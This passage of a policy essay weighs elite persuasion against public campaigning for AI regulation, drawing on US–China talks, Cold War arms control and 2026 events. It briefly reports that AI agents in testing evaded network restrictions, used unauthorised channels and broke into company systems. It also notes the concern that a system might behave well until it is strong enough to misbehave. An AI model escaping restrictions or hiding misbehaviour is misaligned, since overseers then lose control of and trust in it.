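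The British decision is more interesting because no hostile party was in power. Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the companies that make the most powerful models. Public support for regulation was also growing. Transformer cites an Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 72 per cent of Britons said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023. The government still refused to sign, and there is no evidence that this lost it votes. In November 2026, with no general election in between, a different Labour prime minister made AI his priority for the G20. The change of leader had more effect than the steady public majority in favour of regulation.

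### Commitments that depend on one leader

Few of the current international commitments on AI have any protection beyond the will of the person who made them.

| Commitment | What it rests on | What it would take to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement in military decisions | An understanding between Trump and Xi, as Bessent described it | Either leader changing his mind |
| US–China incident channel | Instructions from the same two leaders | Either side failing to answer |
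| Manchester Compact | Burnham's promise to seek it at the G20 | A new prime minister, or a loss of interest |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | A ministerial decision, with no law of its own | Another ministerial decision |
| EU AI Act | Legislation | Further legislation |

The British institute has survived a change of governing party, which the others have not faced. The incident channel may last longer than it seems likely to, for the same reason the 1963 hotline did, if officials start using it before either leader leaves office.

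There is also one binding treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights body with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it, but President Biden left office without asking the Senate to approve it. The treaty doesn't limit how capable an AI system can be.

Campaigners who get an American signature could ask for a slow exit process, which would give the agreement some protection that doesn't depend on public opinion. A little-known clause in the Paris Agreement barred any country from giving notice of withdrawal for three years after the agreement took effect, and then imposed another year's wait. Trump announced the American withdrawal in June 2017, but it became final only on 4 November 2020, the day after he stood for re-election, so the United States stayed in the agreement for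 almost all of his first term. It rejoined under Biden within four months. Trump's second withdrawal needed only the one-year notice and took effect in January 2026.

The other kind is a law against leaving. In December 2023 Congress barred any president from withdrawing from NATO, the Western military alliance, without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Senators Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican, led the measure, which passed as part of a large defence bill. No court has tested it. Congress could pass it because NATO still had strong supporters in both parties, and an AI treaty would need to win similar support before it could be protected in this way.

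## Reaching a rival government that does not answer to voters

A mass campaign can threaten American or British politicians with losing their seats, but not Xi Jinping. No party competes with his, and Chinese demonstrators need permission from the police, who seldom give it. Beijing's win-set, the range of deals it would accept, depends on a small number of officials and the experts they trust. Quiet persuasion has an obvious advantage over mass campaigning there, provided that foreigners can reach those people. American scientists spent three decades trying to reach the equivalent officials and experts in Moscow.

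### Scientists who talked to Moscow

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons, and regular Pugwash conferences followed. The Soviet government decided which of its scientists could attend, so they could not speak freely, but they could report to influential people. At the 1962 London conference, American and Soviet scientists proposed placing sealed, automatic earthquake recorders on Soviet territory to detect underground tests, which would reduce the number of visits by inspectors. That December, after a visit from Norman Cousins, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering to accept three recorders. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests, so the idea went no further for two decades.

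Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) follows an idea from American strategists to Soviet officials, that defending a country against missiles could make war more likely. If one side can shoot down most missiles, the other can't be sure of retaliating, so it builds more missiles, and in a crisis it may feel it has to fire first. A small group of American scientists and strategists persuaded officials in Washington of this in the 1960s and argued for it with Soviet experts at Pugwash conferences and in smaller meetings. Soviet delegates were unconvinced when Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented the case in India in 1964, and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, was still arguing for missile defences to President Johnson in June 1967. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defences.

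Adler's account explains how the argument reached Soviet officials, but they also had other reasons to sign. Missile defences were expensive and worked badly, and in 1969 the US Senate had narrowly approved an American system that Moscow wanted to stop.

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) examines how outsiders' ideas reached Soviet leaders. Because power was so centralised, these ideas rarely got to the top, but those that did could become policy quickly. Mikhail Gorbachev listened to physicists, including Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who had worked with American colleagues for years. They argued that the Soviet Union could defeat Reagan's planned missile shield cheaply, so it did not need to make missile cuts conditional on stopping it. The dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, made a similar argument at a Moscow forum in February 1987.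 Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped the condition, which opened the way to the INF Treaty.

The seismic project of 1986 went beyond giving advice. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May, and by July American seismologists were running instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests in 1985, but the Reagan administration refused to do the same and said it could not verify a ban. The project showed that Moscow would let foreigners monitor the area, which Soviet leaders had resisted in 1963. But when Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during each test, and states did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1996.

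Soviet citizens who campaigned publicly fared much worse. On 4 June 1982, eight days before the New York march, a few Muscovites announced a group to establish trust between the Soviet Union and the United States, asking for little more than direct contact between ordinary people. In August the authorities put one of the founders, the artist Sergei Batovrin, in a psychiatric hospital, and courts later sent other members to prison or into exile. The official Soviet Peace Committee went on organising rallies against American missiles. Western marchers therefore had no partner in Moscow that was free to campaign. A Chinese group demanding a halt to Chinese AI development would probably be treated much as the Moscow group was.

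Pugwash had been meeting for 28 years before Gorbachev took power, and its largest successes came afterwards, which suggests that the scientists' influence depended on who led the Soviet Union. Evangelista partly concedes this, since he says that access to the leader was decisive. The best counterexample is the 1972 treaty, which Leonid Brezhnev signed, though it also had other causes. Defenders of the scientists' role can also argue that if the scientists had only started talking in 1985, Gorbachev would have had fewer proposals ready and nobody at home to vouch for them. PauseAI uses the same reasoning when it builds an organisation before an event that might bring in many members.

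### Track II talks with China

Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts or former officials of rival states, and are often reported back to their governments. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* cites a count of 12 such dialogues on AI between China and the West.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together mainly scientists. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, were among those who endorsed red lines for AI systems. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers. IAPS's *Topics for track IIs* notes that some signatories came from companies.

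The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a series of talks on AI and national security in October 2019, and had held 11 rounds by January 2025. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) gives participants' descriptions of their methods. They published nothing for the first few years, which let people speak more freely. Each side wrote down how it thought military AI could fail, so that neither could justify cutting corners by claiming that the other didn't understand the dangers. They also played out imaginary accidents without saying which country had caused them, and in August 2024 they published a shared glossary.

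DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a game, from a separate series of talks, in which a faulty algorithm kills another country's pilot. The players realised that neither government would believe it was an accident. According to an anonymous American participant, this convinced the Chinese side that general principles were not enough and that the two countries needed detailed standards for testing weapons. The participant also said that former officials brief their old colleagues "over a beer", but could only hope that the same happened in China. This is a serious gap, because the method depends on what the Chinese experts tell their government.

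Track II participants may also overrate what governments will accept. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven people who had taken part in official US–China talks and six from Track II and AI safety work to rate the chances of productive dialogue on twelve topics. The former officials gave better than even odds to only two, nuclear risk and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly everything. This is weak evidence, since he asked only thirteen people and most were his own contacts, but the former officials had more experience of failed talks.

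### Who can claim the 2024 nuclear statement

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had said so, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

Colin Kahl, who led the American side of the Brookings–Tsinghua series, said its members had agreed on this principle and were proud that the presidents endorsed it, but he did not say that their agreement led to the endorsement. The American government had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, so it did not need the idea from them. Before Biden met Xi in November 2023, an outside expert told Breaking Defense that the White House wanted to discuss human control with China (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023).

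Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that officials took more than a year to negotiate the sentence on keeping humans in charge, because Beijing distrusted American proposals for reducing risk and did not want to differ publicly from Russia, which had opposed similar wording. He calls Track II talks valuable but no substitute for contact between governments. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), think the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, since each already intended to keep humans in charge.

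The official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 probably contributed little. Ryan Hass of Brookings calls them "shambolic" in *From Geneva* (2026). The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into trade complaints. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* attributes the nuclear statement to these talks, but VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) reported that they were not believed to have touched on the subject.

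If Track II helped, it most likely did so by making officials in Beijing comfortable with a sentence that Washington already wanted. Chinese records could show whether this happened, but they are closed. The claim that Track II influenced the 2023 summit's agenda is better documented. The anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting said that AI probably would not have been a subject of the summit if unofficial talks had not prepared officials on both sides. This is plausible, but the participant has an interest in saying so. The public record contains no sign that a protest or petition affected either the sentence or the agenda.

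### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Official talks lapsed after Trump returned to office in January 2025, and an announcement by Anthropic revived them. On 7 April 2026 the company said that its Mythos model had found unknown flaws in widely used software and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, then began to worry that American companies would keep such models to themselves and leave Chinese networks exposed. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

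Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the two leaders agreed to start government talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would focus on keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. Anton Leicht writes that frightened banks had drawn Bessent into AI policy that spring, which may explain why the Treasury took the lead. If so, bankers and an AI company did the most to bring about the talks, and neither was campaigning for a treaty.

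During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the governments agreed to set up the incident channel and to hold further talks by the end of November. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, had already held a first session alongside their trade negotiations. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the American side called the November talks the first.

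Track II may deserve some credit for the channel. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who had taken part in the Brookings series from the beginning, published a list of realistic steps on 12 May, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing. One was a way for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. This comes close to meeting the test of whether a campaign's wording turns up in an agreement. But hotlines are a standard diplomatic remedy, and officials could easily have thought of one themselves.

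Shenzhen is harder to assess, because the military understanding rests almost entirely on Bessent's word. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the talks that included it. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, was among the Chinese experts who had publicly proposed something different in May. He wanted to bring other nuclear powers into the 2024 commitment and add detailed rules for carrying it out, but the Shenzhen talks adopted neither idea.

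Officials can claim credit for the incident channel and for whatever Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen, and participants in unofficial dialogues can claim to have prepared some of the people and developed some of the vocabulary. Nothing published shows that the marches, the October 2025 statement or the scientists' red lines affected any of the three meetings.

In November 2026, on the day he met Xi, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI. China's foreign ministry, by contrast, has called for the United Nations to have a central role. The elected leader was therefore the one who publicly ruled out a global agreement, although governments that do not answer to voters are usually assumed to be harder to persuade. Beijing might still refuse inspections or a halt, and Kimmel thinks that it is reluctant to offer the openness that arms control needs.

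### Whether public pressure helps the negotiators

Putnam's two-level game suggests that the effect of public pressure on a rival government depends on what the public demands. A president who can truthfully say that the Senate would reject a weak deal has a reason to hold out for a better one, while a president whose voters are desperate for any deal has less room to refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States wants each side to open 20 data centres to inspectors and China offers 5. If Americans are marching for an agreement by Christmas, Beijing can wait and may get the United States to settle for 8. If the Senate will clearly accept nothing under 15, the American negotiator has a better chance of getting 15 but also a greater risk of getting no deal.

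The Euromissile talks illustrate the danger of public pressure on only one side, since Moscow accepted the zero option only after NATO had deployed its missiles despite the marches. American officials could make a similar argument about AI. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and a movement that halted only American laboratories would give up that lead.

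Public pressure can also make an American offer more believable. Chinese state media have accused Washington of using AI safety as cover for a blockade, and Beijing's first reaction to Mythos was similar. Chinese officials who see Americans marching against American companies have some evidence that the fear of AI is genuine. A strong movement might also persuade them that the next president would keep the agreement, which matters to a government that has watched the United States leave the Paris Agreement twice. Nobody has shown that Chinese officials reason this way about AI protests, and marches of 150 people are probably too small for them to notice.

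American voters had some influence in Shenzhen, but over farming. Trump said he would ask Xi to do more for American farmers. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes a consultant who thought both sides might prefer to discuss an easy subject like agriculture rather than AI and chips. Ng also reports that a farm deal could help Trump at home after Republicans lost ground in agricultural states at the midterms. A president would have the same reason to raise an AI movement's demands with Xi only if the movement had comparable weight in particular states.

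A campaign can lower the risk to its own country's negotiators by demanding limits that start on the same day in the United States and China, with inspections in both. Unlike a demand that American companies stop at once, this does not give Beijing a reason to wait. It is also close to what the San Francisco marchers wanted in November.

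## What happens to each approach in a crisis

Campaigners using either approach expect a crisis to help them. PauseAI wants an organisation in place before some shocking event brings in recruits, and people who brief officials want the right ones to have a draft law when it happens. In decades of research on the politics of disasters, mostly oil spills, earthquakes and nuclear accidents, political scientists have found that a crisis often changes nothing.

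### Policy windows and focusing events

The American political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and congressional staff in the late 1970s for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He found that specialists work on proposals for years, whether or not anyone in power wants them. Occasionally a problem becomes urgent while the political mood favours action. Kingdon called this a policy window. The window closes quickly, so someone has to attach a ready proposal to the problem before it does. Supporters of urban mass transit, for example, promoted the same subsidies as a solution to traffic, then to pollution, then to the energy shortage. Kingdon thought a disaster was rarely enough by itself and usually had to confirm a worry that people already had.

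Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines "focusing events", which he defined as sudden, fairly rare events that are harmful or a sign of worse harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Their effect on policy depended largely on which groups were organised. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, environmental groups were ready, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year after more than a decade of deadlock. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, both the industry and its opponents mobilised, and the debate remained unresolved. Hurricanes had little effect on policy because no organised group was pressing for change.

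Nobody has a reliable figure for how often focusing events change policy, partly because researchers tend to study the ones people remember. Mass shootings in the United States are frequent enough to study statistically. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2020), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, found that one mass shooting led to 15 per cent more gun bills in that state's legislature over the next year. The effect on laws depended on which party controlled the legislature. The number of laws that loosened gun rules rose by 75 per cent under Republicans, while there was no significant effect on the laws enacted under Democrats.

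Attention also fades fast. Gallup found that 58 per cent of Americans wanted stricter laws on gun sales just after a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook school in December 2012. By the next September, 49 per cent did. In between, a Senate amendment to extend background checks failed, with 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

Quiet persuasion should do better in a crisis if leaders turn to plans that have already been drafted. Public pressure should do better if the crisis makes it politically damaging for leaders to do nothing. The Oil Pollution Act fits both predictions, since Congress had old bills to work from and voters were furious. A crisis can also derail an agreement, as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan did to SALT II.

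### The ozone treaty

Insiders can point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Over the next decade, atmospheric scientists and officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UN Environment Programme built a shared understanding of the problem. *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) calls such a network an epistemic community, meaning experts who agree on the causes of a problem and on what to do about it. By March 1985 governments had signed a framework convention in Vienna, which set no limits on CFCs but gave them a place to negotiate some.

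In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. In September 1987, 24 countries agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Negotiators already had a forum, drafts and models, so the plan seems to have been prepared before the crisis.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, denied in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the ozone hole had this effect, saying that delegates set it aside because scientists had not yet proved what caused it. Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) gives the hole more weight because delegates knew about it even if they didn't discuss it, and both accounts could be right.

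American consumers had also acted a decade before the hole appeared. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, they cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half after the warnings of the 1970s. The United States then banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. American companies had therefore lost a market that their European competitors kept, and later preferred limits that applied to everyone. The British and French governments, whose shoppers had not turned against spray cans as much, were among those that resisted strong cuts.

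Experts wrote a treaty to protect the ozone layer, but public behaviour helped determine which governments wanted one. Consumers gave up aerosols without a crisis because they had a warning and an easy substitute, such as a pump spray or a roll-on deodorant. People who fear superintelligence have no product as easy to boycott. AI also lacks an equivalent of the Vienna convention, a forum in which governments have already agreed to negotiate limits.

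### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, according to Yeni Şafak, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around network restrictions, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. Other disclosures followed. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that agents from major technology firms breached the websites of private companies, research institutions and several government agencies.

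These incidents meet most of Birkland's definition because they were sudden and were signs that worse could follow. But the victims were mainly organisations, so few voters could say that an AI agent had harmed them.

People across the industry responded by supporting an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Common Dreams, the letter called on the US government to take the lead in building an international body that would deliberately slow AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside the companies, an industry-wide agreement on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. He committed Anthropic only to the evaluators.

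The letter and the essay drew on inside knowledge, as a briefing does, but they were public, so protesters could quote them. The London march on 21 November headed for Downing Street, according to News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). In Warsaw, a group called Democratism sent about 30 robots to chant for regulation outside a ministry.

### What companies have promised

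The quickest results were voluntary. OpenAI cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and postponed its plans to sell shares to the public. On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord does not slow AI development. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight.

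The president signed an executive order the same day. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), it told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and started work on a new legal definition for Congress to consider, but put no duties on companies. The law firm adds that voluntary promises can influence what courts and regulators regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them.

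The accord gained some detail on 3 December, when officials met the signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX). According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. An auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for the auditors. He has a commercial interest in such rules, but without them a company can hire the least demanding auditor.

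The theory of quiet persuasion roughly predicts this outcome, since the White House called in the companies and got a written accord. The result is still disappointing for the insiders who wanted a slowdown, because only one of Amodei's three requests, outside scrutiny of companies, appears in the accord in any form. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, though Trump has since opposed binding rules.

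### What has become law

Congress reacted quickly but has passed no law on the safety of advanced AI. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies with the largest models to keep the ability to shut them down and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

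The bill would probably not have covered the attack that preceded it. It applies to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and to systems that companies offer to others. The July agents escaped from a test, and at least one of the models they used was unreleased. The bill's sponsors had probably drafted much of it before they knew what had happened, because two days is very little time to write a bill. This supports the idea that politicians turn to existing plans in a crisis, and shows why those plans may not fit the crisis.

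In mid-September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The next day Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for action before the midterm elections "essentially shut". This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, because the incidents had raised the issue, but Trump opposed regulation and members of Congress were leaving to campaign.

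The elections of 3 November may have reopened the window. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They also describe a new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress. Democrats have signalled that they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, so executives may have to testify about the summer under much closer questioning. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the best-known witness due before committees in early December, faced questions about chips sold to China.

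A different shock moved chip policy much faster. On 29 October *The New York Times* published intelligence concerns about Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer that already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. Eighteen days later the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting such chips through data centres abroad and put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Leaders of both parties in the House also backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The department already had the legal power, members of Congress had several bills ready, and hardly anyone in either party wanted to defend the sales. Some of this may have been coming anyway. Still, it looks like a policy window working as insiders hope, though for a policy that treats China as a rival to contain.

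Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Public pressure has therefore produced more binding rules since July than private briefing has. But local opposition to data centres was already strong before the attack, and none of the measures deals with AI agents escaping from tests.

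### What governments have agreed with one another

The incidents have produced no binding international commitment. The US–China incident channel came out of talks that restarted in the spring, before the July attack, and Britain's compact is still a proposal. The international slowdown that staff called for in their letter has no government mandate.

### Whether opinion moved

Most Americans were already uneasy about AI before the incidents, which do not seem to have added many more. In February, 63 per cent told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent in May. After the incidents, between 24 and 28 September, 64 per cent told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In the Pew poll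 16 per cent were "not sure", while almost nobody in the AP-NORC poll was undecided, which should, if anything, have pushed the later figure up.

Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart. In YouGov's late May poll, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76 and 54 per cent. Two pollsters asking different questions can't establish a trend, but a 22-point gap after a 5-point one should worry anyone planning a treaty campaign. The parties still agreed on the goal, and about eight in ten adults thought it very important that the government keep AI under human control.

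The salience of AI probably did rise. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent of registered voters in late May and early June thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI among their two most important issues. In a November exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The two results can't be compared directly, because only the first poll made people choose between issues. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, ranks AI perhaps fourth or fifth among the causes of the Republican defeat, which seems a fair guess. Nobody can yet separate the effect of the incidents from that of electricity bills.

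### Leicht's case against waiting for a wake-up call

In March 2025, sixteen months before the attack, Leicht warned in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that advocates on every side should not count on a shock. Companies may prevent small accidents so well that the first serious one is enormous. Near misses seldom make headlines, and job losses may be too gradual to make the news. Even when harm occurs, AI's part in it may stay hidden. If hackers used a model to help bring down a hospital network, for example, investigators might not find out until a year later, after politicians had passed a law about firewalls rather than AI.

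Leicht also thinks the wrong kind of crisis might come first. If a deepfake starts a stock market panic, policymakers will consult media experts, who will write rules about video. He expects the first shock to matter most, because parties take positions then and keep them. He draws a comparison with the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built against a repeat of the First World War, which the German army went around in 1940. He recommends building alliances with groups that care about other AI harms, and getting much better at tracing an incident to AI while people are still paying attention.

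Events in 2026 partly contradict him. The July attack was close to a near miss, and it became one of the year's main political stories. OpenAI identified its own agents within days, but this was lucky, because it had the logs and chose to publish, which a criminal using a stolen model would not have done. The Kill Switch Act's gap for tests and the attention to data centres are good examples of his Maginot Line. It is less clear that there is only one shot, because Mythos in April, the attack in July and the resignations in September each seem to have added to the one before.

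Greg Jensen, the chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, is gloomier than Leicht. He told Bloomberg in September that history suggested governments would do nothing "until the AI starts killing people".

### Whether to let accidents happen

If that is right, preventing small accidents might make a large one more likely. According to *Automation and its Discontents* (Sterri and Skjelbred 2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne made this argument in 2025. They reasoned that safety work reduces the number of warning shots, meaning accidents bad enough to frighten people but not to destroy them. Without warning shots, the public stays complacent and never demands a ban, so it might be better to allow accidents and use them to win one.

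The argument for letting an accident happen because it might lead to a ban depends on a guess about how likely that is. Suppose, for illustration, that an accident would kill 1,000 people and has a 1 per cent chance of bringing about a ban that would not otherwise happen, and that the ban would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, letting the accident happen would save 800,000 lives on average, against 1,000 deaths. But if the accident were equally likely to provoke a panic that prevents a ban, the benefit would vanish and the 1,000 people would still be dead. The same calculation would also justify causing the accident, which almost nobody accepts.

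Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is morally permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a goal that may never be achieved or may prove unnecessary. They also object on practical grounds that companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, while a huge one might come too late. There might also be no warning if a dangerous system behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave.

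They propose using anger over rapid job losses instead. They think unions could coordinate across borders better than a small elite of safety organisations, and they consider harm from automation more acceptable because automation usually makes societies richer. In the short run this could mean speeding up automation and opposing measures that soften its effects. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. They concede that this is ethically dubious and could help authoritarians. They also concede that campaigners who did nothing to prevent a harm will struggle to exploit it, so one group would have to speed up automation while another organised the backlash, preferably without the public finding out, though publishing the plan has made it harder to keep secret.

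The point about credibility seems right, and it counts against both strategies. A campaigner can try hard to prevent an accident and still have a bill ready in case one happens, which doesn't require anyone to be hurt on purpose.

### What the next year would have to show

The new Congress takes office in January 2027. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need 4 Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators, and at least 31 House Republicans if Democrats hold 259 seats. Wiblin, whose podcast covers AI risk, thinks 60 votes are probably possible but an override would be very hard at today's level of concern. He expects some modest measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, to attract large majorities in both parties.

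The FRONTIER Act is worth watching because it grew out of a draft that its sponsors, a Republican and a Democrat, published in June, before the attack. The act would require independent audits and incident reports, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

| By the end of 2027 | Would favour quiet persuasion | Would favour public pressure |
|---|---|---|
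| New federal law | Congress passes audit and reporting rules close to the June draft, with little public attention | Congress passes limits on development that its leaders had refused to consider before the midterms |
| Republican votes | They come from members who sit on the relevant committees | They come from places where voters restricted data centres, whatever the member's expertise |
| White House accord | Officials turn its existing text into binding rules | Trump replaces it with stricter rules after the polls turn against him |
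| Agreements abroad | Washington and Beijing use the incident channel in a real incident, then widen it | Trump drops his opposition to global rules and gives voters' fears as the reason |

A veto-proof majority in Congress could pass American laws but could not make Trump negotiate a treaty, so the last row is the hardest for either approach.

Pollsters could also repeat the question to which only 6 per cent of voters answered "AI" last spring. If the figure has risen and stays up through several quiet months, the movement will have lasting public attention, which earlier crises rarely produced. If it rises after each incident and then falls again, the drafts in committee will matter more, because whoever holds them will have only weeks to use them.

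## What happens to each approach under backlash

Opponents of a public campaign usually blame it for whatever its angriest followers do, while opponents of elite persuasion ask who is paying for it. Real events since 2022 have supported both complaints. In 2026 the AI industry also spent heavily on congressional elections, partly to show politicians that regulating it could hurt their chances of being elected.

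### Threats, a firebombing and the groups that had to answer for them

In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place. Callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people", according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). No attack followed. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he suggested giving up non-violence, and he was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025 and remains committed to non-violence.

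On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's San Francisco home. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan the same day. Prosecutors say he threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, and that he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

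The suspect had written about human extinction, so attention turned to the campaigners who warn of it. He had joined PauseAI's public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier, but had no role in the group and attended no events. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he posted 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence, and that moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. One message from December 2025 read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI says that he once asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after he was told it would.

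Both groups condemned the attack but still lost time and reputation because of it. When Holly Elmore of PauseAI US arrived in Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, reporters asked her about the firebombing instead. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some of the talk about AI was irresponsible and had consequences, according to Fortune (2026).

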